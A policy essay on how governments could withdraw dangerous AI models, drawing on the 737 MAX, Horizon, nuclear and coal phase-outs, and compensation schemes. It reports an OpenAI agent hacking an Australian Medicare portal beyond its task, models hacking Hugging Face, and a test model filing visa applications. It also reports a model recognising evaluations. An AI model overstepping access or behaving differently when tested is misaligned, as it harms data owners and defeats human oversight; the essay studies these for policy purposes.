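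In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump to vouch for it, and the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data suggested that the two flights had moved in similar ways. The regulators that acted first knew less about the MAX than the FAA did, but they treated two crashes of a new aircraft in five months as reason enough to ground it. An AI regulator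 could adopt the same rule and require a developer to explain a serious incident before its model goes back into use, so that the company no longer benefits when the regulator doesn't know the cause.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot. The FAA was easy to deceive because it relied on Boeing to tell it what had changed.

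### The Post Office believed its supplier

Britain's Post Office, a customer rather than a regulator, depended on its supplier in much the same way. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a company owned by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to cover any missing money. When Horizon showed shortfalls they couldn't explain, the Post Office made many of them pay and prosecuted hundreds. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

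English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records. The Post Office could request a limited number of detailed transaction records a year without paying extra, and it didn't always ask for them. Prosecutors relied on a Fujitsu engineer's assurances about the system. In July 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that the engineer had not disclosed bugs he knew about.

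By then others had noticed the problem. The magazine *Computer Weekly* had published subpostmasters' complaints in 2009, and Second Sight, forensic accountants the Post Office had hired, reported bugs in 2013. The Post Office ended Second Sight's contract in 2015 and kept denying that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. After 555 subpostmasters sued, a High Court judge found in December 2019 that Fujitsu could do this, and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

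Information capture explains the first decade of the Horizon case better than the years after 2013, when managers had been warned and also had their own past decisions to defend. Learning the truth also did not give the Post Office a replacement system. It was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025, when it extended Fujitsu's contract because the planned replacement was years late.

### What outsiders can examine

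Ball lists several safety tasks that only a leading developer could take primary responsibility for, including monitoring how people use a model and giving it to the government for testing before release. Governments therefore need the developer's cooperation even to begin checking its claims, unless a law compels the developer to help. The EU has such a law, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

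American testers have much less power. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the federal testing centre, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff have begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

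Private evaluators work under conditions set by the developer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received confidential information from OpenAI for its August 2025 report on GPT-5. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it, and readers can't tell whether the approval process changed anything important.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private certifiers to compete for developers' business, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government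 could further reduce the risk of lenient auditing by assigning the certifiers itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

Even a developer that shares everything may not know whether its model is safe. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the test will catch fewer dangerous models than its designers expect.

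### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

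| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI had recorded the breach internally | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. It then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Australian prime minister complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government was responsible for only nine of the 92 days, and could have acted in the other 83 only if it had spotted the intrusion itself.

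OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. The agency confirmed the weakness in its own portal within five days, but only OpenAI had the agent's logs. The same is true of the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner, which was candid but still the company's account of its own mistake.

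The Medicare breach did little harm, and the agent was not a product that Australia could have withdrawn. But if a model on sale had done the same, customers might have kept using it for three months before any official knew they had to decide whether to withdraw it.

### A secret that only a few people could check

OpenAI and Anthropic handled a later discovery better. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, which is sensible because attackers could use them. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how prompt they were.

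On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to newer encryption, citing the companies' disclosures. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare. Prince wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was urgent, but that it couldn't share all the details yet. The same day, US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. If a government withdrew a model on secret evidence, hospitals and their patients would also struggle to judge the danger, and they would have more reason to object.

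The NSA at least employs many mathematicians who could check the findings. A practical attack on a code is also fairly easy to confirm, because anyone with the program can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would turn against its users. Barnett expects people to disagree about how much risk a dangerous model poses. The danger may be especially hard to see if the model's main ability is automating AI research.

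### Reports, inspectors and experts

Mandatory reporting is the easiest remedy to adopt. The Trump administration announced a reporting requirement in October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The administration called disclosure a national security obligation but specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) still describes the requirement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

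A reporting deadline usually runs from the day the company discovers the incident. California's law, for instance, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. In the Medicare breach, a 15-day deadline would have shortened the 29 days between discovery and reporting, but not the 54 days before discovery. It could even delay discovery, because a company that searches its logs less thoroughly has less to report. A duty to search the logs on a fixed schedule would avoid this.

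Resident inspectors could search the logs themselves and call the right official. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. But dozens of bank examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and still missed the trades on which it lost about $6 billion. Besides being on site, inspectors at an AI company would need to know which of billions of runs to look at.

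Governments therefore need their own experts for the other remedies to work. Many of the best candidates work at the laboratories, which pay far more, and may want to return there. Hiring them reduces information capture but may mean more officials hope for industry jobs. The industry doesn't always oppose such hiring. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support.

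### What a rival's testimony is worth

Rival developers already have the expertise. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025 to find problems that their own tests had missed. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

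A rival can win customers by exaggerating a danger, but it can also lose by reporting one accurately if its own models would fail the same test. Two companies that test each other may both be lenient. Investors are also biased, because shareholders lose money if the government withdraws the model, while people who have bet against the shares gain. Officials should therefore give most weight to testimony that hurts the witness, such as a developer's admission of danger or Anthropic's praise for o3. Ball warns that companies that share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so a government that wants rivals as witnesses may need to provide an intermediary.

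### Using AI to judge AI

Nobody can read billions of logs in a fortnight, so officials would probably ask another AI model to search them. If that model came from the same developer, it might share the fault they were looking for. A rival's model would be safer but not fully independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

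Officials could limit this problem by using AI to find evidence and people to assess it. If a model points to the log entry in which an agent broke into a server, officials can check that entry, but if it reports finding nothing, they have no such evidence to check, and in an emergency that is the answer they would most want to rely on. They could first make their own estimate of how much the model misses by planting examples of bad behaviour in the logs and counting how many it finds.

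An order to withdraw every general-purpose model would also take away this tool. Officials would have to exempt a few copies to help them decide when to lift the order, and they would need some reason to trust those copies more than the ones they had just switched off.

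## Can opponents of withdrawal be paid to accept it?

Once officials have decided to withdraw a model, they could offer money to the people who object. Suppose the withdrawal would gain the public 100 and cost the objectors 40. If the government pays the objectors 45, they end up 5 better off and the public still gains 55. The economist Nicholas Kaldor made this argument in 1939 about Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Cheap bread was worth more to the public than expensive grain was to landowners, so the government could have taxed bread buyers, compensated the landowners in full, and left nobody worse off.

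Kaldor thought economists should not say whether governments should actually compensate the losers, and governments often haven't done so. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021), in *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups*, note that American and European programmes for people hurt by foreign competition are often underfunded and little used. Another economist, John Hicks, complained in 1939 that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers had usually won without compensating anyone.

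### Why a deal that suits everyone can fall through

Those who would lose from withdrawal have to believe that the government will compensate them. If it promises them 45 next year and they see a 20 percent chance that it will back out, the promise is worth only 36 to them, and they won't accept a loss of 40 in return. Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that people in power can't commit themselves to future actions, because nobody outside the government can force them to keep a promise.

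Voters who approve a compensation deal may not hold the government to it. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023), in *Buy-in for Buyouts*, asked Americans about compensating the coal industry for a phase-out and tax-software companies for simpler tax filing. The buyouts had significant support, but most people did not oppose cancelling the payments once the reform had passed. Those who most wanted the reform were the most willing to cancel.

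People in the survey preferred paying workers to paying companies, and their main objection was that industries that had blocked a good reform didn't deserve the money. A developer that had sold a dangerous model would probably get even less sympathy.

The losers also know more than the government about what they would lose, and have a reason to exaggerate. If they claim 110 instead of 40, the withdrawal no longer looks worth paying for. A flat payment avoids disputes over the size of each loss, but it can overpay some groups and underpay others. Suppose one group would lose 10 and another 30, and the government splits a payment of 45 equally between them. The first group gains 12.5, while the second is still 7.5 short and continues to oppose the withdrawal.

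Finally, compensation can create the same moral hazard as a bank rescue, by encouraging people to build more of what the government may have to stop. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a data centre for a model that has a 20 percent chance of being banned. The data centre would bring in $120 million without a ban and nothing with one. That averages $96 million, which is less than the cost, so the company shouldn't build it. But if the company expects a refund of its $100 million after a ban, the average rises to $116 million and it builds the data centre.

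Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, analysed this problem for land that a government might force its owners to sell. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, concluded instead that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. But the landowners in Miceli's model also authorise how much land the government acquires, and AI investors would have no such say over a ban.

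### Germany's reactors and lignite plants

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by the end of 2022, and the owners sued. A 2016 court ruling forced the government to offer compensation, and in 2020 the court found the offer inadequate. The government settled in 2021. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* lists the payments as €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. According to Greentech Media, Vattenfall had sought just under €4.7 billion at an international tribunal, more than three times what it accepted.

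The owners waited ten years for compensation, but the dispute did not keep the oldest reactors running. Germany had already ordered them offline, and the owners could argue about the amount afterwards because they trusted the courts to award them something. Independent courts are therefore a partial answer to Acemoglu's problem.

Germany agreed to pay power companies before closing their plants that burn lignite, a soft and especially dirty coal. The 2021 agreement gave RWE €2.6 billion and another company, LEAG, €1.75 billion, according to the European Commission's decision on EUR-Lex. The Commission then investigated whether the money would distort competition. Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025) reports that it dropped its last objections in November 2025, more than four years after the agreement. LEAG's plants will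 close in stages between 2028 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire.

About €1.2 billion of LEAG's compensation is for workers and for putting its mines to new uses, and €550 million is for lost earnings. World Energy reports that the payment for lost earnings depends on carbon prices and market conditions. This is sensible, because rising carbon prices might have made the plants unprofitable anyway.

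### What coal phase-outs cost worldwide

Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found 43 countries that had set a date for ending coal power. Twenty-three of them also had policies to compensate those who would lose out, as did South Africa, which had set no date. The payments came to about $209 billion, with Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland and South Korea accounting for more than 95 percent. About half of the total came from abroad.

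Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had a compensation policy. The 20 countries that planned to quit coal without compensation all had small fleets. This fits the paper's claim that compensation is necessary but doesn't prove it, since a government that paid might have been able to close its plants without paying. Many of the closures are decades away, so nobody knows yet whether the payments will secure them.

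Little of the money goes directly to workers. Excluding the international deals with Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, which don't specify who gets what, about 65 percent is for regional development, 23 percent for coal companies, and 6 percent for unemployment benefits and retraining. Some of the regional money may reach workers later, but that may not reassure a miner who loses a job next year.

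Nacke and colleagues also estimated similar payments for China and India, which have the largest coal fleets. Paying to close these fleets quickly enough to limit warming to 1.5°C would cost about $3.2 trillion, with a range of $1.7 trillion to $6.9 trillion. No country that now pays for a coal phase-out from its own budget spends more than 0.1 percent of its GDP a year on it.

### Who got the money and who didn't

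For about 65 years the US government used quotas to limit how much tobacco farmers could sell, and it supported the price. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* recounts how several bills to buy out the quotas failed before Congress passed one in 2004. The buyout cost about $9.6 billion over ten years, and cigarette makers and importers covered nearly all of it. Womach (2005), in *Tobacco Quota Buyout*, put the cost at about five cents a pack.

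Quota owners received $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound, or roughly $16,000 for the average owner and $51,000 for the average grower. Most of the 416,000 owners were landlords who grew no tobacco. Farmers in Pennsylvania and Maryland got nothing because they had left the federal programme years before. Their states also lost about $27 million from an earlier settlement that the buyout cancelled.

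Many growers took the money and quit. The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007. But the law didn't require anyone to stop, and economists at the time expected total production to rise as large farms expanded. Health groups had backed the payments because they wanted the same law to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Congress kept the payments but dropped that part, and the agency didn't get the power until 2009. A government that pays an AI developer should therefore make the money conditional on the model being off.

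Britain's payment to slave owners was far larger for its time. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted the owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, according to HM Treasury (2018). The Bank of England's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* describes the money as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. The government borrowed to pay it, and according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*, the debt was refinanced several times and cleared in 2015.

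The more than 800,000 people who had been enslaved received nothing. According to AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans*, owners' claims to them were valued at about £47 million, and the enslaved had to work off £27 million of that through unpaid "apprenticeship" to their former owners. The payment to owners treated people as property and rewarded those who had wronged them, though it could be defended on the grounds that slavery would otherwise have lasted longer.

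No AI withdrawal would be comparable to abolition, but one part of the objection to compensating slaveholders still applies. If a model had injured people, a government that compensated its developer and gave the injured nothing would be paying the wrong side. It could avoid this by paying the injured first, out of the developer's compensation.

### Six years of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

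In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared two Chinese equipment makers, Huawei and ZTE, a threat to national security. Congress had already decided to pay smaller telephone and internet carriers to replace such equipment, but it provided only $1.9 billion of the $4.98 billion in approved costs, so the FCC could at first offer carriers only about 39.5 percent of their costs (FCC 2026). In rural areas, a carrier that removed its old equipment without enough money to replace it might have had to cut customers off.

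In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. By June 2026, carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Carriers also had problems other than money. In the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), about 35 percent of the carriers that sent in updates reported trouble getting new equipment, 15 percent reported a shortage of workers, and 11 percent reported problems with permits.

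The programme protected customers' phone service, but only because equipment that the government considered dangerous stayed in use for years. In an emergency reversal, the model has to be switched off first and the replacement paid for as quickly as possible.

### How far the same money would go in AI

The table compares these programmes with Anthropic's revenue at its October 2026 rate of about $1.6 billion a week. It doesn't adjust the older sums for inflation.

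| Programme | Total | Main recipients | Anthropic revenue of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear settlement | €2.43 billion (about $2.9 billion) | Four utilities | 2 weeks |
| Huawei and ZTE removal | $4.98 billion | Telecoms carriers | 3 weeks |
| German lignite agreement | €4.35 billion (about $5 billion) | RWE and LEAG | 3 weeks |
| US tobacco buyout | $9.6 billion | Quota owners and growers | 6 weeks |
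| Coal phase-outs worldwide | $209 billion | National and regional governments | 2 years and 7 months |

Compensating one large vendor for three weeks of lost revenue would cost about as much as replacing the Huawei and ZTE equipment. That amount would overstate the vendor's loss if some customers moved to its older models. But it excludes the customers' losses, which nobody has measured and which could be larger.

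Buying out everyone who would lose from a permanent ban on general-purpose models could cost far more than the coal payments that Nacke and colleagues counted. The largest technology companies' commitments of more than $3 trillion are about 14 times those payments. They are also close to 40 percent of a year's US federal spending, the same share that Britain paid in 1833. The companies would lose less than this, since they could reuse or renegotiate some of what they have committed to. Even so, a government facing such a bill would have a strong reason to ban only the most dangerous models.

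### Cash for owners, a working model for users

Governments can also soften a change by delaying it or by exempting investments that people have already made. *Transition Policy*, by the law professor Louis Kaplow, compares these methods with compensation. In an emergency, delay and exemption would both leave the dangerous model running, so of the three, only compensation allows an immediate stop.

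Cash suits shareholders and lenders, who wanted money from the model. When a model is withdrawn, a hospital needs access to a safer one, or staff who can do the work by hand, and a payment next year provides neither. Some users wouldn't accept cash. The users who missed GPT-4o wanted the model itself, and a general who relies on a model in a war can't replace it with compensation.

Paying for continuity should also be easier to defend politically, because voters who resent a payment to an AI company may accept one that keeps a hospital open. Trebilcock argues in *Dealing with Losers* that leaders can get reforms past powerful interests if they reduce the losers' costs and appeal to voters' values as well as their interests.

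A government can't afford to prepare a substitute for everyone. The claims company in the earlier example would lose $295,000 if it switched vendors after a ten-week suspension began. Testing a second model beforehand would cost $150,000 and reduce that loss to $50,000, the result of the second model's slightly worse performance, so it is worth the money only if the chance of a suspension is above 61 percent. But a hospital that has the same switching costs and would lose $5 million in its first week without a model should prepare if the chance is above 3 percent. Public money for continuity should therefore go to users who can't tolerate even a short gap. Most other businesses could wait and claim their costs afterwards.

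### What has to be agreed beforehand

The government needs the power to order a shutdown before it negotiates payment. Without that power, the developer can refuse 45 and demand 95, since the public would still gain 5 by paying. The model also keeps running while they bargain. With that power, the government doesn't need the developer's consent, and the payment only has to discourage the developer from resisting or suing.

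American law usually requires compensation when the government takes property but rarely when it restricts how the owner can use it. A developer might therefore get nothing for a banned model unless a law provided for payment. Such a law could set a rate in advance, like the €33.22 that the German nuclear settlement eventually paid for each megawatt-hour the reactors would have produced. The payments for LEAG's forgone profits also follow an approved formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. For AI, the rate could be a share of the model's average daily sales in the month before the order. Payments should last only a few months, because a newer model would soon have replaced the withdrawn one.

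The tobacco buyout shows one way to make a promise of compensation believable. Farmers received contracts for their ten annual payments and could sell them to a bank for a lump sum. If a later Congress had cancelled the payments, it would then have been defaulting on banks, which are better able to fight in court than most farmers. An AI fund could give critical users similar contracts before any emergency, payable as soon as a regulator ordered a model shut off.

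The industry could pay for the fund, as cigarette makers paid for the tobacco buyout. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's sales would raise about $810 million a year at the October rate, so saving three weeks of the company's revenue would take almost six years. A fund that covered only critical users and the developer's unavoidable bills could be ready much sooner.

With these arrangements in place, officials would have little left to settle in an emergency. They could order the stop, pay for substitutes already on the list, and lend to a solvent developer until its losses were calculated. They could not expect to value every claim or find every affected business within days. If no fund existed, a frightened legislature might approve one quickly, as Congress did in 2008 when it approved $700 billion for the banks in about two weeks. But the Huawei programme waited about four years for the rest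 of its money, so officials should not count on getting funds that quickly.

The law should also make developers bear part of the loss. If the fund paid for rent and wages but not for lost profits, a developer could survive a suspension and still have a reason to make its models safe. A developer that had hidden evidence of the danger would get nothing and would still have to switch the model off.

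## Do disasters break protective coalitions or harden them?

Governments often put off safety laws until after an accident. An AI disaster might persuade a legislature to provide the funds and powers needed to withdraw a system in an emergency, and it could make the system's defenders look reckless. But it could also make the system seem more necessary, as the 2008 crisis did for the big banks.

### Why most disasters change little

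A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the idea in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He thought problems, solutions and politics develop mostly separately. A problem gets worse, specialists work on their own proposals, and elections change what politicians are willing to do. A major new policy becomes possible when all three line up, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity.

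Most opportunities for policy change pass before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can design a solution from scratch, so a solution usually has to exist already (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

Thomas Birkland later studied which disasters get this attention. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. An industry then has no chance to deal with it quietly. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much one has changed politics. An event may break a deadlock, speed up an existing trend, or change nothing.

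Birkland's *After Disaster* describes how public anger over the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended fourteen years of stalemate in Congress over oil spills. The resulting law was strong and required tankers to have double hulls, but it gave owners 25 years, until 2015, to withdraw the last of the old ones.

People who prefer the existing policy can also slow the process down until the alarm fades and attention turns to the cost of acting, as Birkland describes. An AI developer might do this by asking for a thorough inquiry, which would be hard to refuse.

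### What a shock needs to bring about a withdrawal

This research suggests that several conditions must hold for a disaster to lead to a withdrawal. People have to agree that the AI system caused the harm; otherwise, its developer can blame a hacker or a careless customer. Users need a substitute, because without one they may fear losing the system more than keeping it. An organised group has to demand the withdrawal while the public is still paying attention. Officials need a plan and the legal power to carry it out, as aviation regulators had when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

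A shock should strengthen the coalition if people need the damaged system in order to recover. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to contain the danger. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that governments should not rush into laws that could delay the models defenders need. In a larger attack, officials might even give AI more access to their networks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites work on governments that hand over power in one area to deal with a crisis and so lose control of that area.

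Fear of a rival country could also protect a dangerous system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not by itself slow a race to build AI that matches people at most tasks. To use invented numbers, suppose a disaster would do 100 units of damage to each of two countries, whichever one caused it, and the winner of the race has a 10 percent chance of causing one. Each country expects to lose 10 units whether it wins or loses the race, so fear of the disaster gives it no reason to let the other go first. If a warning shot raises the estimated damage to 1,000, the expected loss rises to 100 in both cases, and each country still has no reason to let the other go first.

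The warning could even speed up the race. If each country believes that its own AI carries only a 5 percent risk, winning the race reduces its expected loss by 5 before the warning and by 50 after it. According to the paper, a warning shot would help only if it were severe enough that governments changed the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm.

This argument is weaker when only one model would be withdrawn, because a country can switch that model off and keep racing using other models. The rival may also be preparing for its own AI disaster. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Xi Jinping called for an AI emergency response system in April 2025, and a Chinese standards committee has adapted the country's four-stage procedure for natural disasters and accidents to AI.

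### One accident, three nuclear policies

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Germany, Japan and France responded to the accident very differently.

Germany met most of the conditions for a withdrawal. Its anti-nuclear movement dated from the 1970s and had a political party, the Greens, which won its first state premiership in an election two weeks after the Fukushima accident. A 2002 law had already set out how to close the reactors, although Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives months before the accident. Nuclear power supplied a little over a fifth of the country's electricity, and coal and gas plants could replace much of that. Blame was the one weak condition, since no German reactor faced a tsunami of that kind. Germany still switched off its oldest reactors within days and closed the last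 three in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

Japan switched off more reactors than Germany without passing a law to do it. Its 54 reactors had supplied nearly 30 percent of its electricity. Each one had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom its owner asked local leaders to agree before restarting it. After the Fukushima accident many wouldn't agree, and by May 2012 no reactor was running. Opponents of nuclear power didn't have to win a vote, because reactors stayed off by default. An AI law could similarly require developers to get new permission to run a model after a serious incident.

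Japan's shutdown did not last. The government approved the restart of two reactors that summer because it feared blackouts. Utilities replaced most of the lost power with imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that more of them died from the cold than from the accident. A government that favoured nuclear power took office in December 2012, and utilities had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024.

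Blame was clearest in Japan, but that clarity may have helped nuclear power survive there. A parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made and criticised the plant's owner and the regulator, so the government could respond with a new regulator and stricter rules. If an AI disaster looked like one company's carelessness, a government might similarly punish the company but allow people to keep using its model, or others with the same fault.

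France kept its reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. The state owned most of the company that ran them, and no substitute was available on that scale. The regulator ordered expensive safety improvements. François Hollande, elected president in 2012, promised to cut nuclear power's share to half by 2025, but later governments postponed the target and then dropped it. France closed one plant, in 2020, and in 2022 announced plans for at least six new reactors.

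The three countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove which condition mattered most. France fits the view that dependence makes withdrawal politically impossible, but Japan doesn't. Japan relied on nuclear power more than Germany did and had no cheap replacement, yet it ran no reactors for almost two years from September 2013. Dependence did more to get the reactors restarted than to keep them running after the accident.

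### Three Mile Island stopped growth, not use

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but very little radiation escaped. Birkland found that the accident had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, because the accident's effects were intangible and people had already taken sides over nuclear power.

Most American reactors kept running. The United States had about 70 at the time and more than 110 by 1990, because utilities finished many that were already under construction. New orders almost stopped, but utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because of high costs and weak demand. An AI accident might similarly end the construction of new data centres or the training of new models while existing ones stayed in service.

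The undamaged reactor next to the melted one was already off for refuelling, and regulators kept it off until 1985. It then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. A federal loan will help to reopen it for Microsoft.

### What governments did about AI incidents in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The breach of Australia's Medicare portal drew the strongest political response, although it did little damage. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and file names.

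On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report security incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to make it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

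None of this is law yet. The review creates no new reporting duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), and the government has set no date for introducing the legislation (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had reported that laws starting in 2027 might make reporting compulsory.

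Australia had some solutions ready, as Kingdon's theory requires. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* lists plans that were public before OpenAI disclosed the breach, including a legal duty on AI companies to design for safety. The breach probably sped up a policy that was already coming. OpenAI didn't openly resist. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls.

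President Trump's statements about AI changed over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His condition about China reflects the fear of a rival, which should harden protection after a disaster.

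Other politicians and campaigners want much more. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover existing models. If so, it would withdraw a whole class of systems. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers under California's laws on unfair business practices, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cited company leaders' warnings about the danger (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit*).

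The Paris Call of 9 November was milder. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

| Response | Talk or proposal | Rule in force by early December 2026 | System withdrawn |
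|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's plans | A regulator, safety duties and possible new crimes | None | None |
| Trump administration | Changing statements and a task force | A duty to report incidents, with no stated penalties | None |
| Sanders and Casar | A bill to ban superintelligent AI | None | None |
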